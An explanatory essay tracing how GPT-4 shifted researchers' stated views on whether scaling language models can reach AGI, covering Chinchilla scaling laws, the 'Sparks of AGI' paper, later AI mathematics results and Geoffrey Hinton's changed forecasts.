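# How GPT-4 changed stated beliefs about whether scaling language models could reach AGI

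## What did researchers believe about scaling before GPT-4, and what was GPT-4?

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. In the months around its release, several prominent AI researchers and many forecasters said publicly that human-level AI was much nearer than they had thought. Some of them added that the methods behind GPT-4 might be enough to reach it. Skeptics disputed both points. The debate mixed three questions together: what GPT-4 could do, how far it exceeded expectations, and whether either is evidence that larger versions of existing systems will become as capable as people.

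A language model is a program that estimates how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters.

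Developers first set these values by pretraining. The training program runs text from the web, books and other sources through the network and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next. It does this for hundreds of billions of tokens. The loss, which measures the network's error, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. A network that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training favors the kinds they preferred.

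Scaling means improving a model with more parameters, more data and more computation while the basic method stays the same. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, although definitions differ and a forecast is hard to interpret without knowing which one it uses. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. Someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045, which makes 2045 the median. Surveys of AI researchers about when AGI will arrive usually report medians of this kind.

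The sufficiency claim is that scaling existing methods is enough to reach AGI, but it does not specify when. The claim could be true and AGI still far away if pretraining would produce AGI only with a billion times the computation used for GPT-4, and nobody could supply that much before 2100. AGI could also arrive soon without the claim being true, for example if pretraining stalls and a laboratory finds a different way of learning in 2028 that produces AGI within a year. A researcher who shortens a timeline may therefore accept the sufficiency claim, reject it, or have no view on it.

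### The Chinchilla scaling law

By 2022 researchers had formulas that forecast how loss falls with scale. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published the best-known early version in 2020. They advised developers who had ten times more computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and to increase the training text only 1.8 times. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised that advice. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted this formula to the results:

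L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model. It reflects the unpredictability of text itself, since nobody can always guess a writer's next word.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a finite number of parameters. A and a are constants fitted to the experiments.
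- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a finite amount of text, with fitted constants B and b.

The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the printed constants fit the points poorly, partly because DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

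Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. A developer with a fixed amount of computation must therefore trade parameters against text. Two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, used about the same amount of computation but divided it differently. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The last row of the table is a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its text.

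| Model | Loss from finite size, A/N^a | Loss from finite data, B/D^b | Total loss, including E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times Chinchilla on both counts | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Chinchilla does better with a quarter of the parameters because Gopher had too little text for its size. For a fixed budget C, substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the condition for the best split, a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. Both sides are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, but they are 0.018 and 0.048 for Gopher. Since a and b are nearly equal, the best N and the best D both grow roughly with the square root of the budget, so a developer who doubles one should double the other.

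The formula held up outside the fitted range. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The industry had been wasting computation by training models on too little text for their size. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), GPT-3 had seen only about 1.7 tokens per parameter and Google's PaLM about 1.44, against 20 for Chinchilla, and the new rule cut the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of between 1.75 and 4, depending on scale. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), attributes the nearly constant ratio to the two exponents being nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio of 20 minimizes loss only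 for a fixed training budget, and that developers now often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

The hypothetical model in the last row of the table uses a hundred times Chinchilla's computation but lowers the loss by only 0.088. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%. Whether that small gain justifies the huge expense depends on what a model can do at the lower loss, which the formula does not predict.

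### Why loss does not reveal abilities

Loss is an average over all the training text, and any particular skill affects only a small fraction of it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses evenly among ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens, and a model that can add has a loss near zero. Learning to add would lower the overall loss by about 0.00002, roughly a thousandth of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The loss curve can therefore stay smooth even when a model suddenly gains many such skills. Loss can also fall because of mundane improvements, such as better recall of names or better prediction of punctuation.

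*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, collected cases in which abilities improved abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the full model with 175 billion reached 80%. On MMLU, where blind guessing earns 25%, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30% and the full model scored 60%. The paper compared loss to a seasonal average and individual abilities to the daily weather, which is harder to predict. OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's loss accurately from far smaller models, but still listed some capabilities as hard to predict.

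Both sides of the argument about AGI could cite this gap. Believers in scaling could point to abilities that had appeared without anyone designing them, and doubters could reply that a reliable forecast of a model's loss did not show whether the model would be able to reason.

### Opinion before 2023

GPT-3 brought the claim that scaling is sufficient for AGI into active discussion. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, with much the same design, that could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The independent essayist Gwern drew the strongest conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that simple neural networks become more intelligent, and eventually reach AGI, when they are large enough and learn from enough varied experience, without needing an elaborate architecture.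 Gwern had expected the benefits of size to begin tailing off by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was larger than that and its performance was still improving on trend. It also learned tasks in a way that GPT-2 had not.

The same essay called the hypothesis very unpopular, and in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, Gwern recalled that the GPT-3 paper had met with "much scoffing". But some people in the field were sympathetic to the hypothesis. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, notes that several participants expected the trends to continue in much larger models. That is a weaker belief than the scaling hypothesis, because models could keep improving without reaching AGI.

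A blogger who signs as nost laid out the steps between the two. In nost (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you*, the enthusiasts' argument has four parts:

1. More computation and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss might fall all the way to the unpredictability of text itself, the E of the Chinchilla formula.
3. A model that good would have a large share of all human abilities, because predicting a textbook or an expert debate perfectly requires knowing what the writers know.
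4. The gains in ability come early enough, at scales people can afford, to matter.

nost accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. The abilities that deserve the name AGI might sit in the last tiny fraction of loss above E, beyond any feasible budget. This is a real instance of accepting scaling in principle while denying that it brings AGI soon. Enthusiasts defended the fourth step with the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and nost doubted that the leap was one of intelligence. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well from prompts as BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller, did after fine-tuning. Perhaps size had mainly made existing skills easier to bring out with a prompt. The comparison is suggestive at best, because BERT-Large usually had many more examples to learn from, and nost published the piece as an unfinished draft with some claims already withdrawn.

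Other skeptics tested the models themselves. In 2020, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tried GPT-3 on short everyday situations, such as a drink with something odd stirred into it, and judged 45% of its continuations successful. The blogger Scott Alexander later reran six of the failures on a newer version and got four good answers. Davis and Marcus then repeated the whole set on the newer version in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). The success rate was 50%, and some answers were worse. For example, the newer version miscounted frogs on a log that the older one had counted correctly. They objected that Alexander had retested only failures, and the objection is sound because such a test can only show improvement. But their own result is weak evidence about scaling, because both rounds used versions of GPT-3 and a change of five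 points on 80 examples is within chance.

The best evidence of what the wider field thought is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It ran in May and June 2022. Of the 480 people who completed it, the published results cover only the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Only 17% of them agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the resources that could exist this century, would be sufficient to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, and this was the widest gap between actual and predicted opinion on any question in the survey.

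The statement was about language problems, not AGI. But AGI would have to handle language, so anyone who thought scaling could not solve the important problems of NLP this century had little reason to think it could produce AGI in that time. Probably no more than 17% of these researchers, then, believed scaling was enough to reach AGI. Yet 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI. Many respondents evidently thought the field was moving in the right direction but would still need new ideas, and half expected that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure. The sample was about 5% of eligible researchers. Americans made up 58% of it, Asian researchers were underrepresented, and many respondents had found the survey through Twitter. The exact figures may therefore be inaccurate, but the gap between 17% and 47% is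 too large for these sampling problems alone to explain.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper: 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens |
| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes the Chinchilla paper: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| April 2022 | Google announces PaLM: 540 billion parameters, about 780 billion tokens |
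| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chat version of GPT-3.5 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| Late March 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |

The public saw ChatGPT before GPT-4, but OpenAI said GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, according to Robert_AIZI (2023) in *GPT-4*, a summary written the day after GPT-4's launch. Most people outside the company therefore first saw both systems within four months. People who changed their minds in early 2023 may have been influenced as much by ChatGPT as by GPT-4, so the dates of their statements help separate the two effects.

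OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the new model with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text but produced only text. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, up from GPT-3.5's 70.0%, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, up from 48.1%. It also did far better on many professional exams, including a simulated bar exam. The difference was smaller in ordinary use. People who compared the two models' answers to 5,214 real user prompts, without knowing which model had written them, preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 still invented facts, made reasoning errors, could process only a limited amount of text at once and did not learn from experience. Models available in December 2026 are far more capable. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming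 site Leetcode.

OpenAI disclosed very little about how it had built GPT-4. Its technical report describes a transformer, the same broad type of neural network as GPT-3, pretrained on public and licensed data to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the number of parameters, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the training data and the details of the training method. Outsiders therefore lacked both inputs to the Chinchilla formula, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). They could see that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5, but they could not work out how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better data or training.

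## What did the "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" paper claim?

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* concluded that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of AGI. In the 155-page paper, 14 researchers at Microsoft described months of experiments with the model. They posted the paper online in late March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The lead author was Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician who ran the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research.

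### Access and method

The team saw GPT-4 six months before the public did because Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner and investor. According to *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a This American Life radio program featuring interviews with several of the authors, visitors demonstrated the model at Microsoft's headquarters in September 2022. Before the demonstration, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, worried that the company was spending too much on language models. GPT-4 picked the right answer to a high-school biology question, as earlier systems could, but then also correctly explained the chain of causes behind it. Microsoft let a limited number of employees try the model under nondisclosure agreements, and a small group of them met every Friday to compare results.

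The Microsoft researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output, and Microsoft said the version the public later used was less powerful, according to the Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a May 2023 New York Times story.

Bubeck and his co-authors distrusted standard benchmarks. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast recorded that March, he explained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on, so its training data might have included the questions in any published test. The makers of BIG-bench, a large set of tests from Google, had hidden a code in their files to reveal whether a model had trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Most existing tests were also too easy for it. Exams written for people leave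 out some abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 outscored every human user on a website of mock Amazon programming interviews, but no interviewer checks whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not. Much of what interested the team, such as writing a film review, also had no single right answer, so a response that differed from the answer key could be worse or better.

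So they invented odd tasks that nobody was likely to have written about, and followed up the answers in conversation.

### Three of the tasks

In one test, the researchers asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, and then adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, point up on the bottle cap. Nobody had programmed in the shapes of these objects or the fact that eggs break.

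In the best-known task, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to produce diagrams with code. Its program drew an oval body, rectangles for legs, a mane and a small yellow triangle for a horn. The picture was crude but recognizable. Bubeck was fairly sure that no TikZ unicorn existed online, while his colleague Ece Kamar assumed that GPT-4 had memorized one. The team therefore deleted the code for the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a new session of GPT-4 to add a horn to the altered program. GPT-4 put it on the head. This second test is better evidence than the original drawing, because GPT-4 could not have used a memorized picture to find the head after the change.

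Lee gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. When both return, where does each think the cat is? GPT-4 answered that John would think it was in the basket, Mark and the cat would think it was in the box, and the basket and the box would think nothing. Psychologists use such puzzles to test theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. But this puzzle was a poor choice for a team that wanted unfamiliar questions, because it is famous and GPT-4's training data almost certainly included close variants of it.

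### Definition and limits

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from a 1997 editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which 52 researchers had signed. The editorial describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. It also made contested claims about racial differences in IQ. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of AI marketing, drew attention to the citation in their podcast episode *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023).

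"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" reported that GPT-4 fell short of parts of this definition, most clearly in planning. Bubeck's favorite example starts from a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks which single digit to change to reach a different total, such as 594. A person can work out that the total must rise by 6, notice that each unit added to the first 7 adds 3, and change that 7 to a 9. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and only then did the arithmetic. Because it wrote one token after another and could not go back, the wrong digit became part of the text from which it predicted the rest, and it often made further mistakes to justify the first.

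GPT-4 also retained nothing from one session to the next, and could learn something permanently only through retraining. It made factual errors, such as placing a McDonald's near gate C2 of the Seattle airport, where there was none. It could not prove any theorem that people did not already know how to prove. Bubeck called GPT-4 AGI in lower-case letters, and said he would capitalize the term if the model had memory and the ability to learn.

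### From many tasks to early AGI

The authors' reasoning has four steps:

1. GPT-4 performed well on a very wide range of tasks, including mathematics, programming, medicine and working out what people believe.
2. Many of these tasks were new, so it could not have copied the answers from its training data.
3. A system that performs well on many kinds of new task has general intelligence.
4. The abilities GPT-4 lacked are missing pieces of an AGI, and their absence does not make it some other kind of system.

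Other people independently reached similar conclusions. The software researcher Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did most short intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical educated teenager.

The claim of wide-ranging success rests largely on selected examples. They show that an ability is possible, which was a fair answer to anyone who thought a text predictor could never place a horn on a head, but they don't show how reliable it is. A reader who sees one sensible stack of eggs cannot tell whether GPT-4 produced one in six attempts out of ten or in all ten. Kamar herself told the reporter of the Khaleej Times story that the behaviors were not always consistent. In the same story, Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that the authors had admitted in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal.

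Outsiders could not check the results themselves, because they had no access to the early version of GPT-4. They could give the same prompts to the public version, but a failure would prove little about a model that Microsoft described as stronger. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI by May 2023. That financial interest could have influenced which answers the team chose to publish, and nobody outside could see the rest. Sap described the paper as a case of big companies using the format of research for public relations. However, several of the researchers had begun as doubters. Ronen Eldan, another mathematician on the team, had compared earlier models to his wife, a psychologist who can bluff her way through a few minutes of conversation about advanced mathematics. He gave up this view after long mathematical discussions with GPT-4.

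It is harder to settle whether the tasks were new. Gary Marcus argued in March 2023 that nobody could test the paper's central claim without access to the training data. He also passed on a warning from Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so a new question might not stay new for long. The paper's best evidence of novelty is the altered unicorn, which rules out copying a whole drawing but cannot show how much similar code GPT-4 had seen. Novelty is also a matter of degree, since a question with new wording can still resemble thousands of others.

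Another objection concerned the step from broad performance to general intelligence. Andrea Martin, who studies language and computation at the Max Planck Society, told The Register (2023) that general intelligence is mainly a predictive notion, meaning that a person's score on one test largely predicts their score on another. Bubeck himself said that GPT-4 could solve math olympiad problems and then fail to add two numbers, which does not fit that pattern. He replied that this was a different type of intelligence from the human one, and that nobody should expect an AGI to handle every environment or act optimally, because people do neither. That reply is reasonable, but he also said that intelligence is very hard to define and that we recognize it when we see it, which leaves little basis for arguing with someone who looks at the same output and does not see it. Marcus asked whether a calculator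 might also count as an early, incomplete AGI.

The weakest step is the last one, calling GPT-4 "early", because it predicts that systems of the same kind will become complete, and no experiment on GPT-4 alone could show that. The paper's chosen definition includes both planning and learning from experience. If engineers could add these abilities to a language model fairly easily, "incomplete AGI" was a fair description. If the abilities required a different design, GPT-4 was impressive but not an early version of AGI. Marcus and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held this second view. Not all the authors sounded as confident as their title. Bubeck and Lee said they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and settled on "sparks" to catch other researchers' imagination. In June 2023, Lee was still unwilling to say that GPT-4 truly understood anything.

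### What the paper implied about scaling

The Microsoft team studied only GPT-4, whose size was undisclosed, whereas DeepMind had compared hundreds of models to derive the Chinchilla formula. The team also compared GPT-4's answers with ChatGPT's, but the two systems may have differed in size, training data and fine-tuning, so no one could tell from the comparison which of these explained the difference in their answers.

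Bubeck hypothesized in the Microsoft Research podcast that GPT-4's training data was so large and varied that the network could make sense of it only by becoming intelligent. He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" and expected researchers to spend years finding out whether it was right. His evidence came from other models. In a family of Google models, he said, translation appeared at about 60 billion parameters and the ability to explain jokes at about 500 billion. He also described an experiment in which his group trained one network on systems of equations and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve only problems with as many variables as those in its training data, while the second could also solve problems with more variables. This experiment is evidence for the benefit of varied data, which usually comes with scale but is distinct from it.

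His expectations about timing had changed. As a doctoral student he had thought that machines might handle language some 20 years after they mastered Go, and he had never expected to see what he would call real artificial intelligence. Yet he did not say that more scale would be enough to reach AGI. He thought next-word prediction might be good enough for training, but that a system would need something more to plan and correct itself while producing an answer. He said it would also need a way to run experiments, for example in a simulator, to discover new facts.

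### Had AGI already arrived?

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued without qualification that AGI had arrived. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine Noema, they wrote that the leading language models had already crossed the most important threshold, generality. Earlier AI systems did only the job they were trained for, while the new ones could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages, and take on tasks that users described but developers had not planned for. The essay compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. On this view, GPT-4 was an AGI, though its failures in planning and arithmetic made it a poor one.

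Many people mean more than this by AGI, including the ability to do most human work at a professional standard. A month later, Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, graded how well a system performs separately from whether it does so on a narrow task or on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in November 2023 |
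|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

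Under this scheme, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right that general systems existed, but a skeptic could also correctly deny that AGI existed if the term meant a system that was "competent" or better. "Sparks" fits the lowest general level quite well. The scheme has no category for a system like GPT-4 that was excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others. It also does not cover whether the method behind one level can reach the next.

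### Bubeck and open mathematical problems

In 2023 Bubeck said that a model would remove all ambiguity if it proved theorems that nobody knew how to prove. He considered this plausible but uncertain. His most ambitious example was a future model, GPT-5, proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the prime numbers.

He later left Microsoft for OpenAI. In *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an OpenAI podcast from April 2026, he described a debate held about 18 months earlier on whether scaling language models would help resolve major open problems. He recalled that about 80% of the audience, many of them mathematicians, thought it impossible before the debate, and that the audience was evenly split by the end.

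In August 2025 Bubeck reported that GPT-5 Pro had improved a bound in a published paper on optimization. That autumn he announced that a model had found solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a well-known website listed as open. The model had found the answers in existing papers, some of which were in unrelated fields and used different terminology, but many readers took them for new proofs, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly objected. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) had warned in the summer that experts might not agree on what counts as a discovery by AI. Bubeck said that by April 2026 OpenAI's models had produced more than ten entirely new solutions to Erdős problems.

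Much larger results followed within months. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a longstanding result about how many of the zeta function's zeros obey it. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumors among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI then announced solutions to ten more major problems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers singled out two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* One was the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure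 that finite permutations cannot approximate. The other was a proof that the number of points one can join up in k colors without making a single-colored triangle grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem settled in his lifetime.

These results avoid most of the objections to the 2023 paper. Anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, and one correct proof is enough, even if the company leaves out many failed attempts. Copying is also less likely when no published solution exists, although the Erdős episode shows that someone has to search for one first. By Bubeck's test, AI systems can now produce new knowledge, which GPT-4 could not.

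They do not settle the question put to the audience in 2024, because it was about scaling. In the OpenAI podcast, Bubeck called it the "wrong framing". He said OpenAI had done a great deal of research besides enlarging its models, and he could not attribute the progress in mathematics to any one element. The three researchers behind OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gave a more specific explanation in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, done after pretraining, on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

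## What did Geoffrey Hinton change his mind about, and why?

For about 50 years, Geoffrey Hinton assumed that the brain learns better than a computer does, and that artificial neural networks would improve as researchers made them more like brains. In early 2023 he concluded that digital networks might already be the better kind of intelligence, and he shortened his estimate of how long machines would take to overtake people.

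Hinton's opinion carried unusual weight because he had helped to create the field of deep learning. He began working on neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers thought they would work. In 2012 he and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that recognized objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Google bought their company, and Sutskever later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science.

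### What he said in 2023

Hinton told the American network CBS that "until quite recently" he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but that he now thought it might take 20 years or less (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). CBS (2023) broadcast the interview on 25 March, eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-4. But the interviewer had recorded it on 1 March, according to a description of the video reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023).

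In April Hinton told Google that he was resigning, and the New York Times published the news on 1 May. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator (Lazarus, 2023), he said he was leaving because he was 75 and found technical work harder, because people who work for a company censor themselves, and because he could praise Google more credibly from outside. He had not signed the open letter calling for a pause, and he saw no chance of one because of competition between the United States and China.

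Hinton gave a fuller range in an interview with WIRED that May, which the website cur.at reproduces. He had once thought AI would outstrip people in 30 to 50 years, and now considered 5 to 20 more likely. His March forecast of "20 years or less" already included five years and had the same upper limit, so the May range doesn't show that he had shortened it further. The two forecasts also concerned different events, since the March one was about general-purpose AI, which need not be more capable than people.

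### A better learning algorithm

Hinton's argument starts with the size of the brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. He put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion connections, meaning parameters, according to Hamilton (2023) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. Yet he estimated that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton put the figure at a thousand times at a conference the same week. If a trillion connections held a thousand times as much knowledge as the brain's 100 trillion, each would hold 100,000 times as much as a connection in the brain. Hinton suggested that the networks might have a "much better learning algorithm".

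That algorithm is backpropagation, which his own research helped to establish. It works out how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input, 2, by one parameter, 1, and then multiplies the result by a second parameter, 3. The output is 6, the right answer is 10, and the error is the square of the difference, 16. The calculation runs backward from the output:

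1. A small rise in the output would lower the error by 2 × (10 − 6) = 8 times as much.
2. The second parameter multiplies a value of 2, so a small rise in it would lower the error by 8 × 2 = 16 times as much.
3. The first parameter multiplies the input of 2, and the second parameter then multiplies the result by 3. A small rise in the first would lower the error by 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 times as much.
4. The program raises each parameter in proportion to its effect, here by a hundredth of it. The parameters become 1.48 and 3.16, the output rises to 9.35, and the error falls to 0.42.

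In a language model the same procedure adjusts hundreds of billions of parameters, with the loss as the error.

Neuroscientists had an older rule for how brains learn, which The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) gives as "Neurons that fire together wire together." Under this rule, a connection changes according to the activity of the neurons it joins. The rule doesn't indicate whether the change would improve the final answer, which may depend on many later neurons. Backpropagation provides that information for every connection. But nobody knows exactly how the brain learns, so Hinton inferred from the results of the two kinds of learning that one method was better.

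### Analog hardware and identical copies

The second part of the argument came from Hinton's work on saving energy, which he described at an MIT panel on 7 October 2023, transcribed by the university's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). That spring he had been thinking about analog computers, which could run neural networks on much less power. A digital chip uses energy to keep every signal clearly 0 or 1. An analog chip could store a parameter as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a component, and the physics of the circuit would do the multiplication.

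No two analog components are exactly alike, so parameters learned on one analog chip would not work properly on another. Brains have the same limitation. Hinton told Lazarus that a brain runs on about 30 watts, but nobody can copy one person's connection strengths into someone else's head. Digital computers need far more power, but they can run any number of identical copies of a network.

Copies of a neural network can learn together. Developers give each copy different text, average the changes that backpropagation computes, and apply the average to every copy, so each one benefits from what all the others have read. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) quotes a BBC interview in which Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Networks can exchange gigabytes of information this way, far more than the few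 bytes in a sentence that one person uses to teach another. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has made the same argument.

Hinton told the MIT audience that digital intelligence was probably a better form of intelligence, but one that could not have evolved because it needs so much energy. He also no longer believed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better.

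His description of the copies fits training better than it fits the chatbots of 2023, because GPT-4 could not permanently learn anything from its conversations without being retrained.

### The joke that PaLM explained

Hinton also gave a simpler reason for changing his mind. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, had clearly explained why a joke he made up was funny. For years he had told people that AI would not be able to do this for a long time, and he told WIRED that he had treated it as "a kind of litmus test". PaLM also made him doubt that software had to be nearly as complex as a brain to become much more capable. Fortune (2024) says the joke prompted his public warnings.

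By May 2023 Hinton could no longer remember the joke he had invented for PaLM to explain, so nobody can check how good the explanation was or how much the joke resembled familiar ones. PaLM probably could not have copied the explanation, since the joke was his own, and one success was enough to show that he had misjudged what would be difficult for language models. How much this should have changed his timeline depends on how likely a model still far from AGI would be to explain a joke, which he did not estimate.

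### Was GPT-4 the cause?

Accounts of when he changed his mind differ:

- In 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more data, according to the New York Times story, Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*.
- Over the course of February 2023, in a "slow eureka moment", according to Time.
- "This spring", in his own words to the MIT panel in October 2023.

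The three recollections could describe stages of one change. Hinton may have become more impressed by language models during 2022 and reached his conclusion about digital intelligence in February, which he might loosely have called spring when looking back from October. The CBS recording is better evidence than these recollections because it has a fixed date. He had already shortened his forecast by 1 March, two weeks before GPT-4's release. If he had the idea about analog computing after that, it cannot explain the first change in his forecast.

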